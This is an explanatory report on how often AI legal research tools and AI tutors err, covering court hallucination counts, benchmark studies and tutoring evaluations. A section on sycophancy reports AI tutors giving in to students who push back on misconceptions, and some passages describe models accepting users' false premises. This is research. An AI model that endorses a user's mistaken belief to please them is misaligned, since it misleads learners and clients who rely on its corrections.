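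Even a judge who notices a misrepresented case may not blame AI, because lawyers distorted real cases long before chatbots existed, as NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* points out. An invented case strongly suggests AI, but a slanted summary could easily be a lawyer's own work. If the judge treats it as ordinary bad advocacy, the decision will not qualify for Charlotin's database. A shift from invented cases to misrepresented ones is plausible, but the quarterly totals cannot confirm it. Confirming it would require checking random samples of filings against the cases they cite, and repeating the check over time.

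### How common AI drafting has become

The counts also can't show an error rate unless we know how many documents people write with AI. If that number doubles while the count of bad filings stays the same, the rate has halved. A Stanford study provides the best evidence so far on how quickly AI drafting has spread. Brinsa reports that the researchers examined 127,518 complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) from four county courts in California and Oklahoma between 2020 and 2026.

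AI writing is difficult to detect in legal documents because lawyers reuse standard phrases and draw on a narrow vocabulary. With different settings, one detector classified from 10% to 98% of the same complaints as written by AI, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. To calibrate their detectors, the researchers used documents from Charlotin's database, where hallucinations had revealed that AI had been used. They then estimated how many new complaints resembled these documents more than they resembled filings from before ChatGPT.

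By this measure, the share in Santa Clara County, California, rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. The researchers consider their estimates conservative. The filings they used for calibration came from people careless enough to get caught, so the method may miss AI text that a lawyer has edited thoroughly. Santa Clara includes much of Silicon Valley, so other counties may have less AI drafting.

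The study found AI assistance in a third of complaints, but it did not measure errors, and complaints usually cite few cases because they mainly set out facts and claims. Still, the growth in AI use makes Charlotin's optimism more credible. If AI drafting kept spreading during 2026 while the number of known hallucinations stayed level or fell, the rate of known hallucinations per AI-assisted filing probably fell, though the rate of undetected ones remains unknown.

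### A modest problem or a growing burden

Charlotin thinks the problem is fairly small. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. Many judges disagree. Elrod called it "a problem that is getting worse—not better". In *Kattom v. Bondi* (2026), another federal court in the Fifth Circuit adopted her description of trial courts as burdened by AI hallucinations. In July 2025, a judge in Laredo, Texas, complained that her busy court had "scant resources to spare" for hunting down false citations. In New York, Judge Lee Dunst wrote that because of fake cases, the court had to research lawyers' misuse of AI instead of resolving a routine procedural matter.

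Timing explains part of this disagreement. The judges wrote between April 2025 and March 2026, while the number of cases was still rising quickly. Charlotin also said in April 2026 that the rate was increasing, and he told OPB about a recent day with ten cases from ten different courts. His more relaxed remarks in November came after the counts had started to fall. Elrod's description was accurate when she wrote it but may now be out of date.

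The two sides also measure different things. *Pro Se Automation* covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases over 22 fiscal years, or roughly 210,000 a year. Even if all 1,492 of Charlotin's US entries came from federal civil cases filed since early 2023, they would make up fewer than one in 400 such cases. Many came from state courts, so the documented share is even smaller. Charlotin's view is reasonable for known cases, though the true number must be higher.

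Judges see how much work each of these cases creates. A person can generate a bad brief in minutes, but the other side has to search for every case it cites, and the court may then have to request an explanation, hold a hearing and write a decision. Bloomberg Government reports that in Illinois a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. Courts rarely recover their own costs in this way. In *Fletcher*, three appeal judges had to trace 16 false quotations, question the lawyer twice and write a 15-page decision to impose a $2,500 penalty.

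## How often AI tools get the law wrong

Researchers measure error rates by asking a tool questions and checking every answer, because court decisions can't provide these rates. Their headline figures range from about 1% to 88%. Better tools explain part of that range, but much of it comes from differences in what the researchers asked and what they counted as an error.

### Chatbots answering from memory

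*Large Legal Fictions* was the first systematic test. It used more than 800,000 queries to test four general models on 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts. The models had no legal database to search. Some of the 14 tasks were easy, such as naming the court that decided a case. Others included quoting from the opinion or giving the year the Supreme Court overruled the case. The hardest were stating the holding (the legal point the case decided) and saying whether the case agreed with another one.

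The researchers had an answer key for nine of the tasks, so they measured the hallucination rate as the share of replies that didn't match it. They counted refusals, which were rare, as non-hallucinations. The other five tasks, such as stating a holding, had no key, so the researchers asked each question twice, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. Two contradictory answers can't both be right, so the share of contradictory pairs gives a hallucination rate. This rate is a minimum because the method misses mistakes that the model makes both times.

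On tasks with an answer key, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. When asked whether two Supreme Court decisions agreed, the models were wrong about half the time, no better than guessing. They did best at confirming that a real case existed, but partly because they tended to answer yes about any case. They also did better on newer and more prominent cases, as one would expect if models are most accurate about what appears most in their training data. These models are now several generations old, so the 58% figure doesn't show how often a current chatbot hallucinates.

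### The first test of Lexis and Westlaw tools

Legal publishers said that searching a real database would solve hallucination. In February 2024 a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval in the company's Westlaw tool "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". That spring, Magesh and colleagues tested such claims with 202 queries, which they registered publicly beforehand so they couldn't later pick out the ones that made the tools look bad.

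| Type of query | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General legal research | 80 | A practice question for the bar exam |
| Specific to a place or time | 70 | Whether employers in one federal circuit must accommodate a disability that makes commuting hard |
| False premise | 22 | A request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Who wrote the majority opinion in a named case |

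The researchers read every answer by hand and applied the two tests described earlier, correctness and support. Answers that passed both counted as accurate, while refusals and correct answers without a citation counted as incomplete. Another reader independently labelled 48 of the answers and agreed with the original labels in 85% of cases.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
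|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17–19% | About half |

GPT-4, without a search tool, hallucinated on 43% of the same queries, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*. Retrieval therefore helped, and it helped Lexis+ AI a great deal. Ask Practical Law AI's figure in the fourth column is close to Lexis+ AI's mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. It could search only the publisher's practice guides, and when it did give a full answer, it was wrong about half the time.

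Westlaw's tool also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, and a longer answer has more chances to contain a mistake. If Westlaw's tool had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 31% of its full answers would have contained one. In fact, 44% did, so length might explain a bit less than half of the gap between the two tools.

A lawyer can't tell from these rates how often an ordinary query will go wrong. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, since those are the ones that need research, and they say that only the suppliers know what users really ask. Both companies disputed the findings, and Thomson Reuters said its own tests had found a lower rate. Both have since replaced the products. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025 and Thomson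 Reuters a new CoCounsel in August 2025, and advises caution in applying the old results to the new products.

### Where retrieval goes wrong

Retrieval works well against invented cases because the model can copy a citation from a retrieved document. But for the answer to be correct, the search also has to find the right document, the document has to be current law for the relevant court, and the model has to read it correctly. If these steps succeeded 90%, 95% and 90% of the time (made-up figures), all three would succeed about 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.9).

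Magesh and colleagues found failures at every step.

- **The wrong document.** They asked Lexis+ AI about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule. It described and cited a case about deadlines in the Tax Court.
- **The right document, misread.** Westlaw's tool reported that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised players' intellectual property in the online game Second Life. The passage it cited was describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.
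- **An overruled authority.** Lexis+ AI stated a rule on searching cars from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as good law. In support it cited *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned *Arturo D.*
- **A similar term.** They asked Lexis+ AI about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases. It relied on a source defining "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term.

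The first and last of these are hard to fix with a better search engine alone, because most search systems look for similar text, and legal relevance depends on much more than similarity. In one bar exam question, an airline asks a court to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. The question was about negligence, but a system can't search for negligence law until someone has identified that as the issue.

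Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool tended to hallucinate for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. One hallucination could have several causes. These figures suggest that Lexis+ AI had more to gain from better search, and Westlaw's tool from a better model. The attributions are partly guesswork, though, because the researchers could see which documents each tool had retrieved but not which passages the model received.

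One safeguard may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. The researchers suspect that it wrote the statement first and then added citations, leaving out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, users saw the false statement without the flagged citation that could have warned them.

### A comparison with lawyers

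An AI tool's error rate is more informative when compared with a human one. For *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, the testing company Vals AI collected 200 legal research questions and reference answers from large US law firms. It gave the questions to ChatGPT with web search and to three legal AI products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers experienced in research answered the same questions using any tool except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them.

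The AI products scored between 78% and 81% for accuracy. The lawyers scored 71%, according to Legal Tech Monitor. Vals AI also graded the quality of the cited sources, and the legal products averaged 6 points more than ChatGPT on that measure. The overall scores, which also counted presentation, were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers.

An average accuracy of 80% could mean that anywhere from 20% to 60% of answers were flawed, though LLRX reads it as one wrong answer in five. Each answer earned from 0 to 3 points, and an answer with small factual errors could still earn 2. An 80% average is 2.4 points, or 0.6 points lost per question. That loss would result if 20% of answers were flawed and all of those scored zero, or if 60% were flawed and all of those scored 2.

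The lawyers scored lower overall, but they received fewer zeros than the AI products, and Vals AI thinks they lost marks mainly because their short answers left out parts of the model answer. Such omissions are less dangerous than stating the wrong law. Even so, the AI products scored higher on three-quarters of the questions, by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. This is good evidence that AI research tools were already competitive with ordinary unaided legal research in July 2025, when Vals AI collected the answers. The models behind such tools have improved since.

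The best-known products are missing from the comparison. Legal Tech Monitor reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to enter its Vincent AI but later withdrew. Vals AI let suppliers withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) confirms that at least one major supplier took part and then kept its results private. Suppliers with poor results had an obvious reason to withdraw, so the published scores may overstate how well the market as a whole performs. An earlier Vals AI report, from February 2025, covered Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel and the assistant made by Harvey, a legal AI company. However, it tested them on jobs such as summarising documents and extracting data from them, so its results are weak evidence of how well they find and state the law.

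Neither Magesh and colleagues nor Vals AI provides a research error rate for the current Westlaw, Lexis or Harvey products. *Farris*, the 2026 case involving CoCounsel, shows that errors still happen but not how often. The authorities cited in that case were real, but some quotations were false. One would expect this kind of error to remain after retrieval has removed most invented cases.

### Invented citations in successive GPT models

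Many people draft court documents with an ordinary chatbot. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether newer chatbots invent fewer cases. The researchers took real filings that contained hallucinations, worked out prompts that might have produced those filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight GPT models. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The researchers looked up all of the more than 8,000 citations in the responses.

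Early GPT-3.5 models invented around 25% of their citations. By mid-2024 the rate for GPT-4o had fallen to 1.23%, but GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57%, a rise too large to be chance. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and GPT-4o cited much less famous ones than GPT-3.5, which relied heavily on landmark decisions. Citing obscure cases may make an argument better tailored, but each citation is riskier and harder for the reader to check.

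The count includes only citations that lead nowhere or to a case with a different name. It leaves out real cases that the model misdescribed, so the full error rate must be higher. But one company's models may not represent the rest, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.1. The result is best taken as evidence that a general improvement in a model doesn't guarantee fewer invented citations.

### Getting AI to check the citations

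Liu, Stammbach and Henderson also tested whether AI could find such errors. They took 1,000 excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when briefs were very unlikely to contain AI text, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of holdings written by older models. Several models then looked for the errors as agents that could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, over many steps.

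As a checker, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the real errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its warnings were right (its precision). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the model Opus 4.8, found fewer of the errors, 62.8%, but 76.1% of its warnings were right.

| Planted error | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Case that doesn't exist | 100% | 94% |
| Citation that belongs to another case | 100% | 84% |
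| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page number | 53% | 4% |

Wrong page numbers were the hardest errors to detect, partly because free copies of opinions often lack the official page numbers, which appear in commercial databases. Missing data also caused false alarms. Of 132 genuine citations not found on CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% as hallucinations, GPT-5 25% and Claude Code 11%. The better checkers searched other sources before classifying a citation. Self-represented litigants without a Westlaw subscription lack the same data.

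False alarms would be a bigger problem in real use. About a quarter of the citations in the test set contained an error, far more than in a typical brief. If only 7% did, and the checkers flagged genuine citations as often as before, the share of flags that were correct would fall to roughly 14% for GPT-5 and 42% for Claude Code. A clerk could still save time by checking only the flagged citations, but shouldn't treat a flag as proof of an error. GPT-5 also found more than ten human mistakes in the old briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

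### Law that models have read less about

Most tests use American federal law, which is probably the easiest law for models to get right. In *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, Alrajeh (2026) asked three free models without search to name the article that governs a given matter in two privacy laws, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's newer Personal Data Protection Law. The models were right 94% to 100% of the time on the GDPR, but only 7% to 40% of the time on the Saudi law.

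Alrajeh asked every question in both Arabic and English, and the language made little difference. A compliance officer in Riyadh would gain little by switching to English, because the models lack knowledge of the law itself. The wrong answers were also easy to believe. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong article numbers were within three of the correct one. Across the whole test, 91% of the models' false citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

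Some questions deliberately included a false premise. The Saudi law leaves certain deadlines to separate regulations, so the right response to "Which article of the law sets the 72-hour deadline?" is that none does. The models named an article in six of nine replies to such questions. Another question asked about Article 32, which the Saudi government has repealed, and two of four replies described its contents as if it still existed. These counts are tiny, partly because the free services limited daily use and Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers. But the gap between the two laws is much too large to be due to sampling chance.

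Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, had GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus write 189 exam essays, and a law graduate checked every law and precedent the essays mentioned. Of the 441 precedents, 67% were false, compared with 15% of the 2,575 mentions of laws. The models likely did worse on precedents because the training data repeat the main legal codes far more often than any one precedent.

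Giving the models the relevant statutes, in addition to sample answers, cut Claude 3 Opus's rate of false mentions from 18% to 5% and o3's from 31% to 23%. GPT-4o's rate fell only from 12% to 10%. Without the statutes, GPT-4o had the lowest rate of the three, but it also wrote the worst essays, which averaged about 17 marks out of 100 and mentioned far fewer laws and cases than o3's. A model can keep its hallucination rate down by citing very little. All three models are now old, and current ones would presumably earn much better marks.

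### The same question in three cities

*Place Matters* shows how much can depend on a user's location, which users often leave out. The researchers took 100 problems from a legal advice forum on Reddit and removed every clue to the location. One concerned a tenant still waiting for a deposit 45 days after the lease ended. The researchers then set each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney, and asked three leading models of late 2024 to answer it and to name and summarise the law that applied. They asked each question ten times, took the most common response, and had qualified lawyers compare the summary with the real law.

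The summaries contained a hallucination in 45% of cases for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney. Many of these errors were minor. For example, a model correctly gave 21 days for the Los Angeles deposit but cited the wrong subsection of the right law, which counted as a minor hallucination. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%.

When the models made a mistake about a law, they usually named a real one but got the section or its content wrong. They hardly ever invented a whole law. In Sydney, they did better with the Fair Work Act, which covers all of Australia, than with the tenancy act of the state of New South Wales. Hallucinations appeared in 39% of responses citing the Fair Work Act. The tenancy act came up 32 times, and the models never summarised it correctly. Housing had the highest error rate of any subject across the three cities, which is unfortunate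 because tenants often have no lawyer.

In this study the models always had the city, which a real tenant might not mention. Vals AI's test also specified where to look in each question, as in "Search California primary law". Both sets of error rates therefore leave out mistakes about location and are probably too low for people who don't say where they live.

One Vals AI question does show AI tools wrongly assuming context that the question left unstated. It was about remedies in California when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers understood that the question concerned securities sales and scored 100%. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some answered about real estate, where people use the same two words.

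### Questions that rest on a mistake about the law

Models from 2023 often accepted false legal premises. The retrieval tools that Magesh and colleagues tested a year later did much better, and were more accurate on false-premise queries than on any other type. When asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process, Lexis+ AI answered that only intentional action can, and cited supporting cases. Agreement with a mistaken user contributed to only 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and to none of those in Westlaw's tool.

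That is encouraging, but the test had only 22 such queries, and some of their premises were absurd, such as the theft of sunlight. Ask Practical Law AI rarely hallucinated on them mainly because it refused to answer most of them, and it still accepted the false claim about Justice Ginsburg's dissent. In Alrajeh's test, the false premise was a plausible article number, and the models accepted it in 19% of cases. They also confirmed only 58% of true pairings, so some of their rejections of false ones probably reflected poor knowledge of the law rather than detection of the error.

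One of Vals AI's test questions accidentally pointed to the wrong jurisdiction. Three of the four AI products caught the error and answered under the right law, as did the lawyers. This was only one question, and Vals AI dropped it from the scores.

### Why the studies disagree

The same answer can pass in one study and fail in another. Here is how three studies would treat four common kinds of answer, assuming that any legal point the tool makes is correct.

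| Answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | Liu, Stammbach and Henderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented case | Hallucinated | Can earn full marks for accuracy, but loses marks for sources | Hallucinated |
| Cites a real case that doesn't support the point | Hallucinated | Can earn full marks for accuracy, but loses marks for sources | Not counted |
| Cites nothing | Incomplete | Can earn full marks for accuracy, none for sources | Nothing to count |
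| Declines to answer | Incomplete | Usually zero | Nothing to count |

The unit matters as much as the definition. GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% is a share of citations, while the 33% for Westlaw's tool is a share of answers, so the two can't be compared directly. The GPT documents averaged about 11 citations each. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being false, a document with 11 citations would have a 1 − (1 − 0.0657)¹¹, or about 53%, chance of containing at least one false citation. For GPT-4o at its best, the chance would be 13%. Real errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower both figures. Still, a lawyer who files a whole brief should care more about the rate per document than the rate per citation.

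The studies also used questions of varying difficulty. The large early study drew cases at random, including trial court rulings that hardly anyone asks about. Magesh and colleagues looked for hard questions, while Vals AI asked law firms for typical ones. Some of the apparent improvement between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from easier questions.

Access to search probably makes the largest difference to accuracy. In Vals AI's test, ChatGPT could search the web, and it matched the specialist products on accuracy. A model without search can only draw on the law as it stood when its training data ended. LLRX describes an administrative law exam in which OpenAI's o3 applied the *Chevron* doctrine, a rule about deferring to government agencies, because its training data ended a month before the Supreme Court overruled the doctrine.

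A randomised trial with 127 law students, which LLRX also describes, also suggests that retrieval reduces hallucinations. Students who used Vincent AI, a tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as students who used no AI. Those who used o1-preview, an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations. The trial can't isolate the effect of retrieval because the two tools differed in other ways. Unlike the other studies, it measures how many errors remain after a person has worked with the tool's output.

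## Errors AI tutors make

An AI tutor can go wrong in more ways than a legal research tool, because it has to work out what the student has done and why, as well as get its subject right. Even a tutor that always knows the right answer can misread a student's working or give a correct explanation that doesn't suit the student.

### Three errors with one equation

The most obvious error an AI tutor can make is to give a wrong fact or solution. For example, when helping a student solve 2(x + 3) = 14, the tutor might multiply only the x by 2, get 2x + 3 = 14 and say that x is 5.5 instead of 4. A careful student can catch this by putting 5.5 back into the original equation, which gives 17 instead of 14.

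The tutor can also misread the student's work. Suppose a student solves 2(x + 3) = 14 by dividing both sides by 2 to get x + 3 = 7, and then finds x = 4. A tutor that expects students to multiply out the bracket first may reply that the student made a mistake. This is a hallucination even though the tutor would solve the equation correctly itself, because it presents as fact something the student's work doesn't support.

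Feedback can also be correct but rest on a wrong assumption about the student. If the student answers 5.5, the tutor might explain that the 2 multiplies both terms in the bracket. The tutor has assumed that the student doesn't know this rule, but the student knows it and copied the equation without its brackets. Checking the explanation against a textbook would not reveal the problem. Tutors make similar assumptions about a student's level, the methods the course has covered and the notation it uses. A calculator would have prevented the wrong solution but neither of the other errors.

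### Feedback on a statistics exam

*Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) documents all of these errors in GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam at LMU Munich. In January 2024, 70 students in an introductory statistics course worked through 38 exercises on a platform called StudyLabs. The platform sent GPT-4 each student's answer along with the exercise, the lecturers' solution and the scoring guidelines, and GPT-4 wrote the feedback. A researcher who marks the real exam read all 2,389 pieces of feedback, and a colleague checked those the researcher had flagged.

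Of the feedback, 167 pieces (7%) contained at least one error, or between two and three such pieces per student over the whole exam. Errors appeared in about 11% of the feedback on wrong answers, compared with under 3% on right answers, so the students who most needed help received more of them.

The researchers counted as an error anything that might confuse a first-year student, including a stray English word in German feedback, and this raised the error rate. But GPT-4 had access to the correct solutions. A student who asked a chatbot of that time without giving it the solutions would probably have seen more errors.

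Two exercises produced 64 of the 167 errors. In one, students had to read quartiles from a new table, but GPT-4 kept using the data from earlier in the question. In the other, a regression included a variable coded 1 for households with children and 0 for those without, but GPT-4 treated it as the number of children. With a hypothetical coefficient of −200, GPT-4's interpretation would be that each extra child lowers spending by 200 euros, but the coefficient actually compares households that have children with households that don't.

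GPT-4 told ten students that their correct answer was wrong. They had written that each extra euro of income goes with 0.3021 euros more spending on holidays. GPT-4 told them the right figure was 30 cents, probably because the lecturers' solution gave it as "30 cents".

Another 14 errors concerned chi-squared, a statistic that measures whether two categories are related. There are two valid ways to calculate it, and the lecturers recommended the shorter one. GPT-4 correctly displayed the shorter formula, but its explanation, though also correct, was for the longer method.

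Herklotz and colleagues separate errors that students can easily notice from convincing wrong explanations. The easily noticed errors include the rejected 0.3021 euros and the birds and fish that GPT-4 added to its feedback on a table of dog and cat ownership. The added animals were one of fewer than five outright inventions of this kind. Easily noticed errors waste time and may unsettle a student who was unsure of the answer.

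The convincing errors include explanations that confused ordinal variables, whose values have an order, with nominal ones, whose values don't. A beginner has little reason to doubt such an explanation and may learn the misconception. The researchers used their own judgement to decide which errors were convincing, and didn't test which ones the students noticed. In an end-of-term survey, 93% of respondents rated the feedback as useful.

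In a second study, *Beyond Correctness* (2025), the same group (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues) examined whether a newer model or a better prompt would improve the feedback. They ran 179 answers from the next year's mock exam through GPT-4o in four set-ups and recorded what kinds of advice each reply contained, but did not measure error rates.

Nearly every reply told the student whether the answer was right and why, but at most a quarter explained the underlying concept. Ippisch and colleagues suggest that the model had no course materials, so it would have had to guess what background would help. A carefully written prompt did better overall than fine-tuning (further training on examples), which cost about 27 times as much.

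Both studies used models that are now old, so the 7% rate is mainly of historical interest. Missing course information is a more lasting problem, because a stronger model also has no access to what a lecturer recommended last week.

### Wrong work accepted and sound work rejected

Students sometimes reach the right answer by a wrong method. A student asked for (−8) − (−5) might reason that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer must be negative because the question has negatives in it. This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same reasoning also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

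Imran and Bulathwela (2026), in *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, examined 20,964 real answers and explanations from Eedi, an online maths platform. About 2% combined a right answer with faulty reasoning, and two questions accounted for 71% of these. In both questions, a common mistake happened to give the right number, so a teacher could remove much of the problem by changing the numbers.

Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, caught 84% of 61 such cases and wrongly flagged 6% of sound answers. Because sound answers are far more common, most of its flags would be mistaken. Imran and Bulathwela estimate about four false alarms for each real case. They seem to have applied the 6% to all the other answers, including the 38% that were simply wrong, where a flag would be justified. Counting only the sound answers would give between two and three false alarms for each real case, which is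 still a lot for a teacher to sort through. Giving the model more time to reason made it slightly less accurate overall.

*The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) reports a later test in which models could also mark an answer as needing clarification. Gemini 3 Flash identified 70.5% of the faulty cases outright and put another 18% in that category. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of sound answers. When a model marks an answer as needing clarification, asking the student a follow-up question seems sensible, since it does little harm if the reasoning turns out to be fine.

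The opposite error is rejecting a valid method because it is unusual. The clearest evidence comes from AI grading, which also requires judging a student's work.

- In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), the model sometimes lowered a mark because a proof took a different approach from the instructor's. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course allowed them to skip.
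- *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) found that a grader could recognise a solution as valid and still deduct points for untidy or nonstandard presentation.
- In *Bridging Qualitative Rubrics and AI* (2026), an engineering student wrote the complex number −j/4 in another standard form. The grader acknowledged in its comment that the two were equivalent, and marked the answer wrong anyway.

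A reference solution seems partly responsible. It helps the model get the maths right, but the model may then treat that solution as the only correct one, as GPT-4 did with the 30 cents. To address this, Khan Academy had Khanmigo list the ways a student might have reached an answer before it replied. DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, reports in *Khanmigo Math Computation and Tutoring Updates* that this significantly improved the maths conversations, but gives no figure.

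Human tutors misjudge answers too. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students, participants reported five mistakes of this general kind with a human tutor and five with an AI tutor. In one case, the AI tutor accepted an answer that said a program discards everything except strings, when it discards the strings. In another, the human tutor marked a correct answer wrong but noticed the mistake and retracted it almost immediately. These counts are small and include only mistakes that students noticed.

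### Agreeing with a mistaken student

Sycophancy is especially harmful in tutoring because much of a tutor's job is correcting false beliefs. Students tend to state those beliefs as facts. A student who thinks that (x + 3)² equals x² + 9 will probably write it as one line of their working and ask for help with the next line. The misconception is then a false presupposition of the question, and the student may defend it when the tutor objects.

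*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) introduces EduFrameTrap, a benchmark that measures how often AI tutors give in when a student pushes back. It contains 360 misconceptions, 60 each from mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, economics and computer science. In each dialogue, a simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, the student pushes back, and the tutor replies again. The researchers scored only the tutor's second reply.

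The student pushes back in one of three ways. In the squared bracket example, the student might point out that the rule does hold in arithmetic modulo 2, where 6x counts as zero.

That is true but irrelevant in a school algebra course. Or the student might appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right") or to the tutor's kindness ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). The benchmark combines each kind of pressure with three levels of student confidence, which makes nine dialogues per misconception. The main results come from 252 of the misconceptions, or 2,268 dialogues per model.

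| Kind of pressure | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced context that doesn't apply | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Appeal to kindness | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| All dialogues | 14.2% | 14.0% |

The two models' overall rates are almost identical, but their weaknesses differ. GPT-5.2 gave in most often to students who wanted reassurance, particularly in economics (28.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in most often to students who used advanced terminology, particularly in chemistry (30.2%). Greater student confidence made little difference to GPT-5.2, while Claude gave in to advanced terminology most often when the student sounded least sure.

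The true rates may be higher. The two models that wrote the replies also judged them. The researchers reviewed the 530 cases in which the judges disagreed and found sycophancy in 520. GPT-5.2 had missed all of its own sycophantic replies and most of Claude's. The researchers also rechecked 98 cases in which the judges had agreed, and found 10 more sycophantic replies that both had missed. If that share held for all such cases, the overall rate would be about 23%, though a sample of 98 gives only a rough estimate.

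Kasneci and Kasneci discuss several objections, including that a tutor may be right to defer to a teacher's notation and that blunt correction can discourage a struggling student. They answer that any degree of gentleness is acceptable, and that a tutor's reply fails only if it endorses or substantially blurs the misconception. That standard seems fair, although the high rate of disagreement between judges shows that it is hard to apply.

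A more serious limitation is that models generated the misconceptions and fixed templates supplied the pressure, so nobody knows how often real students push back this way. Scoring only the second reply also makes it hard to tell whether a tutor gave in or never corrected the student. The study covers two general-purpose models, and both developers have since released stronger ones.

### Accuracy figures for Khanmigo and LearnLM

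Khan Academy tracks a "math error" rate for Khanmigo but has not published it in its main account of the system, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026). The rate covers cases where the tutor states invalid maths, rejects a student's valid maths or accepts invalid maths. It excludes correct explanations that don't suit the student.

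An automated judge counts the errors, but it misses 41% of those that human experts find and wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. If 5 in every 100 cases contained a real error, the judge would catch about three of them and wrongly flag about five other cases. Udeshi and colleagues correct for these mistakes when they compare versions of Khanmigo, so the corrected counts can still show whether a change has helped.

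DiCerbo told LA School Report that Khanmigo's error rates are lower when it can refer to problems, hints and answers that people have written and checked. No such material exists for problems that students bring in from elsewhere, so a reasoning model first writes a solution for the tutor to use.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and Eedi describe a trial of LearnLM, a version of the Gemini model trained for teaching, with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and human tutors approved, edited or replaced each one before the pupil saw it. They approved 76.4% with no changes or only trivial ones, such as deleting an emoji. A later review found five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts.

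That rate is very low, but it was measured under favourable conditions. The tutors reviewed only the messages they had edited or rewritten, so the count would leave out any error a tutor missed the first time. LearnLM was also given the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so it didn't have to diagnose anything from scratch. Most of the tutors' edits weren't corrections of errors, and 44% of them adjusted the pace, often because a pupil was losing patience with repeated questions.

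The 0.1% for LearnLM and the 7% for GPT-4 in Munich are not directly comparable, because the Munich researchers checked every piece of feedback and counted anything confusing, while the LearnLM reviewers looked for factual errors in a quarter of the messages.

### What stronger models still miss

Calculation errors are now a small part of the problem. DiCerbo explains that early versions of Khanmigo needed a calculator to get sums right. Khanmigo now has a separate "math agent" that can run code to check a student's working. Between October 2025 and April 2026, Khan Academy gave this agent a faster model, shortened its replies and stopped using it where no maths was involved, and accuracy held steady. Leading models can now reliably solve ordinary school exercises without such help.

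AI tutors are less reliable at finding out what a student has done wrong. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) gave four commercial models the same tutoring conversations and had an automated evaluator score their replies.

| Model | Noticed the mistake | Located it | Gave a clear next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.5% | 72.5% | 46.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Instant | 98.0% | 75.5% | 59.5% |
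| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5% | 77.5% | 54.0% |
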